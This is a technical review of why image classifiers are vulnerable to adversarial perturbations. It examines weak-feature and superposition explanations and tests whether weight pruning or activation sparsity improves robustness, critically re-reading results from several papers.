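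The proof requires a very large number of weak features. It compares robust and weak features by raising each feature's strength to at least the third power, then adding up the results across patches. If one patch has a robust feature of strength 1 and the others have weak features of strength 0.1, the cubes are 1 and 0.001, so the image needs far more than 1,000 weak patches. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. With weak features of strength 0.3, that 1,000 drops to about 37, but the proof also assumes that robust features are much stronger than weak ones.

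The two papers' results don't conflict. Adversarial training can suppress fragile features if they are separate from robust ones, but if the fragility is a small impurity in every useful feature, there are no separate fragile features to discard. Springer and colleagues found that fragile and robust features overlap, which makes the second case plausible for photographs, though real networks may well contain both kinds of fragility.

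### When training doesn't settle, or keeps a misleading feature

Adversarial training may fail to make even a linear classifier discard its non-robust features. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and the trainer take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. It proves that these alternating moves may never converge for a linear classifier on simple data with robust and non-robust features. The game does have a single equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

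Adversarial training can discard a weak feature, such as one with a mean of 0.03y, when the attacker can shift it by up to 0.06. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.06y, which changes the mean to −0.03y. The best classifier for the attacked data then gives the feature a negative weight, so the attacker adds 0.06y instead. The mean becomes +0.09y, and the best weight is positive again. At equilibrium, the attacker subtracts exactly 0.03y, which makes the feature useless, and the classifier ignores it.

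In practice, the trainer changes the weights slightly after each attack instead of fully retraining the classifier, so the swings are much smaller. The example still shows that training may not reach the robust classifier even when that classifier is the right solution to the training problem.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, such as the grass behind a cow, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In a linear regression model, training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks had this effect. Training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the genuine ones.

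The dual-norm rule explains the pattern. Suppose the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the genuine one, so that ordinary training ignores it and gives the genuine feature a weight of 1. Moving a tenth of that weight to the copy changes the penalties as follows:

| Weights (genuine, spurious) | ℓ∞ attack: sum | ℓ2 attack: length | ℓ1 attack: largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
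| 0.9 and 0.033, copy three times as large | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Sharing the weight between a feature and its copy makes the model harder to attack in ℓ2 and ℓ1, which can justify a little extra noise. In ℓ∞, sharing helps only when the copy is larger than the original, because a smaller weight on the copy then has the same effect on the output.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image networks on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. So adversarial training doesn't select the features a person would consider relevant. A background can have a large signal, and an attacker with a small budget can't turn grass into sand.

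### Superposition as a rival explanation

In all these accounts, vulnerability depends on which features a network uses and how it combines them. A rival explanation is that it comes from how the network *stores* them. Networks seem to represent features as directions in the space of their internal activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more than 20 features if their directions overlap. This is superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads feature j as

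$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because most features are absent from ordinary inputs. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing their signs so that they all push feature j in the same direction and the interference adds up.

As in the weak-feature account, many small contributions add up to a large one. But here the contributions are overlaps between directions inside the network, which don't depend directly on how well a feature predicts the label. Even two perfectly reliable features can interfere with each other, so dropping weakly correlated inputs would help only if it left the network with fewer features to store.

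*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation, using small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

A geometric calculation suggests why. If 100 directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.2. Ignoring the ReLU, an ℓ2 attacker can then move a feature's reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as if the feature had its own dimension. The squared error is five times as large, which equals the number of features per dimension.

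### Do robust networks have less superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. First, they varied how often each feature was present. When features are rarely present together, overlap causes less error, so the networks store more of them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks limited to 10% of the average input's length, but vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

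They then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one. The robust networks arranged their features in patterns very similar to those of ordinary networks, but they were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

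The drop in these measurements could come from less overlap between features, smaller weights, or both. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition by the total squared length of the feature directions and interference by the products of those directions. Shortening every direction by 29% would halve both figures without changing the angles between them. It would also leave the pattern of features the same, which matches what they observed. Comparing the angles would show how much of the drop is due to shrinkage.

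The evidence from real networks is more indirect, because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features in a large learned dictionary. They expected rebuilding the activations to be harder when a network has more superposition. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

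Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no other hypothesis that would explain this, but there is at least one. If a robust network's activations vary mainly along a few directions, an autoencoder can rebuild them easily whether or not the features overlap. They had rescaled the activations before training the autoencoders, but this wouldn't remove correlations between neurons. (The description of the networks also contains an error. It gives the four stages widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of ResNet-50. ResNet-18 has widths of 64 to 512.)

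They also found that attacked images activated 1.1 times as many of the autoencoders' features as clean images did after the first layer, and 2 to 4 times as many after the third block. We would expect this if attacks work through interference, but any unusual input might have the same effect on an autoencoder trained on ordinary images.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't manipulate superposition in real networks, and so can't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. They argue that if superposition is the main cause, a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, because a network that stores fewer features has less capacity.

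### Superposition in classifiers

The networks in those toy experiments reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy classification task. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the label is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this information through m dimensions, so the classes have to share dimensions when k is larger than m.

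For such a linear network, the ℓ2 attack that best favours class t over class s has an exact formula:

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

Here Wₑ compresses the input, and the vectors w compute the class scores from the compressed version. Stevinson and colleagues found that PGD attacks closely matched this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, and concluded that attacks exploit superposition. The match is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because in a linear network the formula gives the gradient of one class's score minus the other's. A gradient attack should therefore follow it with or without superposition. In an independent replication, the attacks matched the formula even when every class had its own dimension and the attacks failed.

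The better evidence comes from varying the number of classes per dimension. The table shows the original and replication results for robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
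| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replication trained longer and used a stronger attack than the code behind the original results, which may explain why the results differ. Robust accuracy falls in every column as classes share dimensions.

Each step down a column of the table also adds classes, which could make the task harder by itself. But robust accuracy differed greatly even with nearly the same number of classes. It was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions (18.7% and 70.5% in the replication). So compression can make a classifier fragile even when every input feature is genuine evidence for its class.

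Superposition may also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data made every network arrange its classes in nearly the same way, 98% transferred. The replication found the same trend.

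### Real image classifiers stay fragile with less overlap

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they varied the layer's width from 2 to 10 dimensions. At a width of 2, overlaps between the ten class directions predicted well how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 at a width of 10.

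Widening the layer hardly made the networks more robust, though it should have if these overlaps caused most of the vulnerability. The table gives accuracy on unmodified images and under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Width of the layer | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In networks of this design, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 over the same range. Yet the attack left about 20% of originally correct answers intact in the narrowest network and only about 15% in the widest. Stevinson and colleagues present these results as evidence that the vulnerability isn't due only to a lack of capacity. They count equally against the idea that superposition in the last layer causes most of it.

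Superposition in earlier layers could still matter, since widening the last layer would not remove it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. They found that in networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay made attacks follow the overlaps more closely, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that regularization may create vulnerability. But the correlation measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps, not how often they succeed.

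### Dropping fragile features to reduce superposition

The two explanations could both be right. If adversarial training discards fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition falls. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis.

Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0, calling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features, so adversarial training clearly caused the 70 to be dropped.

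However, the experiment used amplitude to define which features were non-robust, which determined the result in advance. The attacker's ℓ2 budget was 10% of the average input's length, and the large features determine nearly all of that length. By a rough calculation, the budget was between 0.9 and 1.4, while a small feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could create or erase any small feature and have most of the budget left. The result fits the linear theory, but it doesn't test whether training drops features that are weakly correlated with a label, because the task has no labels.

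Elimadi's first experiment also complicates this explanation. All 100 features had the same range of values and were equally likely to be present, so none was inherently less robust than another. Adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training at every sparsity level tested. Elimadi attributes this to distinct classes of features, but the data in this experiment had no such classes. A simpler explanation is that overlap between features does more harm under attack, so the network stores fewer features even when they are all equally good. If so, superposition would cause the network to drop features, whereas Elimadi argues that dropping fragile features reduces superposition.

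Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others than the kept ones did, but the method as printed can't measure this. It computes interference from WWᵀ, where W has 20 rows for the hidden units and 100 columns for the features, so the result is a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden units. Comparing features requires the 100-by-100 matrix WᵀW. The formula may be a misprint, and the code may have used the right matrix, because the next step averages the interference over kept and dropped features, which is impossible with only 20 values.

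Even with the right matrix, the comparison would mean little. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when its column in W is shorter than 0.01, but rescales W before measuring interference. The reported values near −1 for opposite pairs suggest that this gives every column length 1, which would magnify the dropped columns at least a hundredfold. At their actual size, these columns hardly interfere with anything, and their directions may be little more than leftovers from training.

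## Does pruning a deep network's weights make it robust?

Weight pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller and faster. With the best current methods, a pruned deep network is about as robust as the dense (unpruned) one it came from, and nearly all of that robustness comes from adversarial training. Pruning could plausibly make a linear classifier more robust by removing weak features, because each weight belongs to one input, but removing a weight from a deep network need not remove any feature.

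### A pruned network can still read every pixel

Take the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 weak features, and a network whose first layer has 100 neurons that each read all of them. That layer has a million connections. Remove 99% of them, so that each neuron keeps a different 100 features. The next layer can still add up the 100 neurons, so the network still averages all 10,000 features. As before, it is right 99.87% of the time without an attack and 0.13% of the time at ε = 0.06. (ReLU units don't prevent this, because adding a constant to each neuron can keep it above zero.)

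Real sparse networks also keep access to their inputs. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) started with 1% of the possible connections between the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and a layer of 1,000 neurons. At that density, each pixel has about ten connections, and the chance that a given pixel has none is about 1 in 23,000. Convolutional networks lose even less access because each filter slides across the image. A 3×3 filter with only one of its nine weights left still reads pixels all over the image.

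Structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or filters, is closer to feature selection than pruning individual weights is, because each neuron computes a feature. But the remaining neurons can still combine information from every pixel.

Pruning's effect on robustness depends on whether adversarial training is used and at what stage. Researchers have pruned ordinary networks, pruned adversarially trained ones, and used adversarial images to decide which weights to remove.

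### Pruning an ordinary network

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made the early case for pruning in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. In their theory of linear classifiers, sparse weights help against ℓ∞ attacks but do not generally help against ℓ2 attacks, which agrees with the dual-norm rule. For deep networks, they reported that moderate sparsity helped against both types of attack, but that very sparse networks became more fragile. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, describe an earlier finding of this pattern, in which networks could become more fragile once fewer than 5% of their weights remained.

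Guo and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason. Suppose a network's score for its chosen class exceeds its score for class k by a margin m, and the difference between the two scores changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Then an attacker who wants class k needs a change of at least

$$\frac{m}{L}$$

They proved that an upper bound on the average L falls as the share of randomly removed weights rises. This doesn't show that pruning makes a network robust, because pruning can also shrink the margin, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the proof as they outline it, the bound also falls only because of the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero. A network in that state gives every image the same scores, so it is perfectly robust but can't tell images apart.

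That chance is also tiny at moderate sparsity. Suppose each neuron has 300 inputs, half of them inactive, and pruning removes 90% of the connections. The proof's lower bound on the chance that a given neuron switches off is then 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 million, and every neuron in the layer would have to switch off at once. So the theorem gives almost no reason to expect moderate pruning to help.

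Guo and colleagues' two main measures also have limits. They were accuracy under the one-step gradient attack and the average size of the ℓ2 change that the DeepFool attack needs. The one-step attack is weak, and a larger average change doesn't guarantee robustness at a useful perturbation size. For example, if pruning doubled the necessary change from 0.5/255 to 1/255, the network would still fail at 8/255.

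Other early studies disagreed. Guo and colleagues mention two from the same period that reached opposite conclusions. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the field and found contradictory results. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) cite one study in which heavy pruning of the smallest weights substantially reduced robustness, and another in which structured pruning of ordinary networks made them nearly as robust as adversarial training would. They suggest the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers prune, when they prune and how they train the network.

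### Domain-aware pruning

The most favourable recent result for pruning an ordinary network comes from Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. They mainly wanted to help networks recognize objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested it on a domain left out of training.

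To choose which weights to keep, they computed how the loss in each domain would change each weight. They favoured keeping a weight if every domain's loss pushed it in the same direction, which they took to mean it was useful everywhere, and favoured removing it if the directions differed. They froze the weights and trained only the choice of which ones to keep, without using any attacked images.

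They then attacked the dense network and a version with 80% of its weights removed. The table gives accuracy under PGD on PACS, a dataset with seven classes and four domains.

| ℓ∞ budget | Dense, familiar domains | Pruned, familiar domains | Dense, new domain | Pruned, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| 1/255 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 46.1% | 65.0% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 46.2% |
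| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

The gains were large at small budgets but mostly disappeared at 8/255. The pattern was similar on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes. On its new domain, pruning raised accuracy from 11.6% to 19.8% at 2/255, but only from 1.9% to 2.3% at 8/255.

The attacks were weak. PGD took five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others, and Sazdar and colleagues report no results from AutoAttack, gradient-free attacks or PGD with more steps. PGD always did more damage than the one-step attack, and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, but these healthy signs don't rule out gradient masking. For example, learning which weights to keep might have enlarged the network's outputs, which Croce and Hein showed can weaken PGD without making the network more robust. Partial masking could also produce the widening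 gap under PGD that Sazdar and colleagues argue shows real resistance.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. The pruned network had up to 100,000 extra training steps to learn which weights to keep, and the dense network had none. Sazdar and colleagues also tested a version without the domain rule, but they report only its ordinary accuracy. Attacking that version would show whether the robustness comes from removing domain-specific weights or from learning any sparse mask. They also note that disagreement between domains is not the same as sensitivity to an attacker.

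### Robust to lost connections

*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks* reports a different kind of favourable result, one that does not concern adversarial examples. Sulyok and colleagues kept their networks at 99% sparsity and, after every pass through the data, removed a few connections and added the same number elsewhere. The networks remained accurate on MNIST and three similar data sets.

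Sulyok and colleagues removed connections or altered weights in the network, then measured accuracy on normal images. Their abstract mentions an "adversarial attack", but the experiments didn't alter the images, so gradient masking isn't relevant. Removing the smallest 80% of the remaining weights did little harm, whereas removing the largest few percent reduced accuracy to its minimum.

Adversarial training can make a network less robust to losing weights. Dangarikar and Merkel trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and then set random weights to zero to imitate faulty hardware. The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary ones.

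### Pruning an adversarially trained network

Pruning could also preserve robustness that a network already has. Dangarikar and Merkel tested this by removing the smallest weights from adversarially trained networks and then retraining the networks. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3 and averaged the results over five runs.

| Weights removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
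|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% | 91.17% |
| 20% | 98.35% | 92.25% |
| 40% | 98.32% | 91.26% |
| 60% | 98.39% | 92.32% |
| 80% | 98.33% | 89.59% |

The robust accuracies vary by about one percentage point between runs, so these differences are mostly noise. Pruning had little effect on robustness on this easy task.

Networks can be pruned less when their task is harder. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared the weights of VGG-16, a standard image network, after ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR images. The adversarially trained networks had fewer weights at zero, which suggests that they are harder to prune. By contrast, Lunk and colleagues found that input gradients became sparser with ℓ∞ adversarial training. A network can therefore depend less evenly on its inputs while using more of its connections.

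Ye and colleagues pruned during adversarial training instead of afterwards. Their method keeps two copies of the weights. It trains the first on attacked images, with a penalty for moving away from the second. It then rebuilds the second from the first, adjusting for past differences between them, and keeps only the largest weights or filters. Repeating these steps brings the copies together, so the network adapts gradually to losing the smaller weights or filters.

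On MNIST, they compared a small network with one that started four times as wide and that they pruned down to the same size:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 98.25% | 0% |
| Small, adversarial training | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Wide, pruned to the small size during adversarial training | 96.22% | 89.41% |

The 11.35% accuracy exactly matches the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the small network had probably learned to label every image "1". The pruned network is the same size and is robust, so the small design can hold a robust solution, but adversarial training from scratch failed to find it. Ye and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a lack of capacity. Pruning helped by letting training start in a larger network, where robust solutions are easier to reach. Ye and colleagues also found that giving a small network the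 large one's starting weights was not enough to make it robust.

In their comparison of pruning methods, removing individual weights preserved both kinds of accuracy better than removing whole filters or columns of weights.

### Choosing weights with attacked images

A weight's size is only a rough guide to how much robustness depends on it. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, therefore used the adversarial loss itself to decide which weights to remove. The method starts with an adversarially trained network and gives every weight an importance score s, which at first is proportional to the weight's size. It then freezes the weights w and solves

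$$\min_{s}\; \hat{L}\big(w \odot M(s,k)\big)$$

Here L̂ is the loss on attacked images, M(s, k) is a mask that keeps the k weights with the highest scores, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask value of 1 or 0. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the mask has no useful gradient. The method therefore computes gradients as if the mask values rose and fell with the scores. After choosing the mask, it continues adversarial training on the remaining weights.

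HARP, a 2023 method by Zhao and Wressnegger, is similar but also learns how many weights to remove from each layer. By then there were so many of these methods that their results were hard to compare. In *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), Piras, Pintor and colleagues sorted them by when and how they prune, and re-tested published methods with a common benchmark. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that the specialized methods are only marginally better than pruning by weight.

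Some of the same researchers then tried to improve the choice of mask in *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They observed that small changes in the scores can change which weights survive. Their method moves the scores slightly in the direction that raises the adversarial loss most, then updates them to lower the loss at that point. It aims to find a mask that stays good when the scores shift slightly.

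They tested HYDRA and HARP with and without this addition, using AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Weights removed | ResNet-18, HYDRA | ResNet-18, HARP | ResNet-18, HARP with S2AP | WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA | WideResNet-28-4, HARP | WideResNet-28-4, HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.36% | 49.36% | 49.36% | 50.12% | 50.12% | 50.12% |
| 80% | 47.55% | 48.86% | 50.10% | 50.17% | 50.08% | 51.28% |
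| 90% | 46.76% | 49.47% | 50.34% | 50.17% | 50.52% | 51.83% |
| 95% | 42.95% | 48.29% | 49.50% | 49.22% | 50.57% | 51.04% |
| 99% | 36.10% | 42.24% | 42.98% | 42.28% | 44.68% | 44.93% |

### Do pruned networks beat their dense originals?

On CIFAR-10, pruned networks are sometimes more robust than the dense network, but only slightly. Without S2AP, HARP's best lead over the dense network in this table is under half a point, about the size of the variation between runs. With S2AP, the best lead is 1.7 points. At 99% sparsity, every pruned network in the table is at least five points less robust than the dense one.

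Even the small leads don't show that removing weights made the networks more robust. After pruning, Piras and colleagues trained the remaining weights for another 100 passes over the data, as many as the dense network had in total. For S2AP they also used adversarial weight perturbation, a training method that improves robustness in dense networks too. The dense networks got neither the extra passes nor the perturbation. Before this extra training, the WideResNet with 90% of its weights removed led its dense version by only 0.7 points, and the pruned ResNet-18 led its dense version by 0.2.

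Removing whole channels sometimes raised robust accuracy further above the dense network's. HARP cut the computation in VGG-16 to a quarter and reached 47.37% robust accuracy, compared with 45.09% for the dense network. But when it cut the computation to a fifteenth, robust accuracy fell to 37.38%.

The results on SVHN are too erratic to support a conclusion. HARP raised VGG-16's robust accuracy from 45.71% to 49.16% at 90% sparsity, but lowered WideResNet-28-4's from 42.35% to 34.70%. With S2AP, the WideResNet was more robust at 99% sparsity (36.26%) than at 90% (31.00%), which suggests that differences between training runs matter more than sparsity.

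Pruning reduced robust accuracy more on ImageNet. The dense ResNet-50 had 36.82%, while HARP with S2AP had 34.60% at 80% sparsity, 25.61% at 90% and 15.75% at 99%. These figures need some caution because *S2AP* gives the attack budget as 8/255 for every evaluation, and 36.82% at that budget would be higher than the best ResNet-50 on RobustBench achieves even at 4/255. The ImageNet tests probably used a smaller budget, or the dense figure came from a weaker attack. Training after pruning was also much shorter than on CIFAR-10, so longer training may recover some of the loss.

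When moderate sparsity does improve robustness, a plausible reason is that it reduces overfitting. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are often far more robust on their training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that sparsity during adversarial training narrows this gap considerably while keeping standard and robust accuracy competitive. A network with fewer weights can memorize less of its training data, whether or not it uses weakly correlated features.

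### Robust networks made from random weights

One experiment in *S2AP* isolates the effect of choosing which weights to keep. It uses the robust lottery ticket method, which starts with a network of random weights and, without training them, searches for a mask that lowers the adversarial loss.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 95% of its random weights removed had 68.56% standard accuracy and 34.90% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained dense network had 81.55% and 49.36%, so selecting from random weights without training them achieved about 70% of the dense network's robust accuracy. The method failed with VGG-16, where robust accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

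This result is impressive, but the method isn't an alternative to adversarial training, because the search uses attacked images at every step. In effect, the search trains each weight by choosing between zero and its random starting value. Selecting weights can make a network robust if the selection rule favors robustness, just as selecting pixels by signal size made Tsipras and colleagues' linear classifier robust.

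### How concentration creates sensitive directions

Structured pruning works best on a network that already relies on a few strong neurons, because removing the others then changes little. Barsbey and colleagues studied whether such a network, which they call compressible, is less robust. In a compressible network, a few neurons or a few directions hold most of the total weight in each layer. A layer stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are called singular values.

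Let W be the weights of a layer with h inputs and h neurons. Its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Suppose the k largest singular values hold all but a share τ of their total, and the k-th is (1 − β) times the largest. Barsbey and colleagues proved that the largest stretch, ‖W‖₂, lies between two limits:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\tau^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \;\le\; \|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\;\|W\|_F$$

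Both limits rise as k falls, so a layer that concentrates its weight in fewer directions can stretch a perturbation further.

For example, a layer with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and a Frobenius norm of 10 could spread its weight evenly over 100 directions. Each singular value would then be 1, and an ℓ2 change of 0.1 in the input would move the output by 0.1. If the layer spread its weight evenly over only four directions, each singular value would be 5, and the same change could move the output by 0.5. The layer would amplify an ordinary image fivefold only if the image lay entirely within those four directions.

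The lower limit supports the paper's argument better than the upper limit, which the main text emphasizes. A rising upper limit allows more sensitivity but doesn't require it. The upper limit is also loose here, allowing a stretch of 25 in the four-direction example even though no stretch can exceed the Frobenius norm of 10. The lower limit in that example is exactly 5, so a layer this concentrated must have a sensitive direction.

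For ℓ∞ attacks, the important quantity is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, as in a linear classifier. In the simplest case, only a of the neurons have any weights, each reads b inputs, and all the weights have the same size. The furthest that an attack of size ε can move a neuron is then

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{b}{a}}\;\|W\|_F$$

In the example layer, the sensitivity is 10ε when all 100 neurons read all 100 inputs. Keeping only four neurons at the same Frobenius norm raises it to 50ε. If each of those four neurons then reads only four inputs, it falls back to 10ε. Sparsity therefore increases the sensitivity when it leaves fewer neurons, but reduces it when it leaves fewer inputs per neuron.

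The experiments are consistent with this. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which makes individual weights sparse, could offset the harm from concentrating a network in few neurons under ℓ∞ attacks, but it did not offset the harm from concentrating the network's weight in few directions under ℓ2 attacks.

Barsbey and colleagues cover a whole network by multiplying the limits for its layers and correcting for how well the layers' sensitive directions line up. They make this correction because a perturbation that one layer amplifies does little harm if the next layer is not sensitive to its direction. In a small network with two hidden layers, the resulting bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured rise in loss under attack, though the bound was about ten times too high.

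### Testing concentrated networks

Barsbey and colleagues then trained networks with penalties that push them to rely on fewer neurons or directions. They attacked most of them with AutoPGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, and checked one set of results with the full AutoAttack. The table gives results for a pretrained ImageNet Swin Transformer that they fine-tuned on SVHN, with an attack budget of 2/255.

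| Strength of the penalty | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Standard accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy fell by more than three-quarters. A vision transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, though its standard accuracy also fell by nine points. Adversarial training made networks more robust overall but didn't remove the harm from concentration. As in the early pruning studies, a little sparsity sometimes helped, but more of it hurt.

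They also found that, in a small network with concentrated singular values, successful perturbations lined up with the few directions that the first layer stretched most. Concentrated networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. This makes sense if every image shares the same few sensitive directions.

Barsbey and colleagues made most of these comparisons before removing any neurons, so the results show the effect of preparing a network for pruning. They tested pruning itself by removing filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, a normal one and one also trained to be compressible. The compressible network kept its accuracy much better under heavy pruning, but its standard and robust accuracy were both lower at every level of pruning than those of the normal network before pruning.

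After fine-tuning, even on attacked images, the pruned networks still lost robust accuracy much faster than standard accuracy as pruning increased. Limiting the differences in size among the strongest filters, and pruning each layer according to how concentrated it was, helped preserve both kinds of accuracy.

These findings may explain why methods like HARP lose so little robustness. Barsbey and colleagues measured the largest sum of absolute weights into a neuron and found that it was lower after HARP than after a simpler pruning method with ordinary training. It was also lower after grouped kernel pruning, which uses no adversarial training, so adversarial training can't be the only cause. Neither method is designed to limit these sums.

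## Does suppressing weak internal activations make a deep network robust?

Weight pruning removes connections permanently, whereas activation sparsity turns off some neurons for one image and can turn them back on for the next. Each activation is a feature, so activation sparsity is the closest thing in a deep network to keeping only the strong features. None of the most heavily tested versions has added robustness. Better attacks broke two early defences, and a more careful method called MeanSparse now scores slightly below the networks it was meant to improve.

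### Weak on one image or weak as a predictor

When a network classifies a new image, the label isn't available to show which activations point to the right class. Most methods use an activation's size as a proxy, although a feature can be large on a given image and still be almost useless for predicting the label.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, each weak feature has a signal of 0.03 but a standard deviation of 1, so many have values of 1 or 2 on any one example. Suppose a classifier sets every weak feature between −2 and 2 to zero, which removes about 95% of them, and averages the rest. It is right about 94% of the time without an attack and 6% of the time at ε = 0.06, compared with 99.87% and 0.13% when it averages them all. Heavy suppression therefore lowers accuracy without an attack, and the attacker can still reverse nearly every decision. The attacker's small shifts move some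 features past the cut-off and others back inside it, and both effects favour the wrong class.

Suppression works much better when features are usually absent and clearly visible when present, as in the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li. In the earlier example with a million patterns, the attacker shifted every pattern by 0.00001. Suppose the network could measure each pattern separately and ignore any reading below 0.0002. It would still detect the 400 patterns in the image, each with strength 0.05, and the attack would have no effect on the absent ones.

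The attacker can adapt by concentrating the budget on fewer patterns. The budget is large enough to push 2,500 absent patterns just past the cut-off, but this moves the output by only 0.08, compared with 1.6 for the original attack on the unprotected network. Shifting the 400 patterns that are present moves the output by about 0.2, which is still too little to reverse most decisions. So whether suppression helps depends on how the network's features behave, and in real networks we aren't given a list of separate patterns to threshold.

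An attacker also has some control over which activations look strong, so a rule that keeps the strongest ones will keep any that the attack has made strong.

### Stochastic activation pruning

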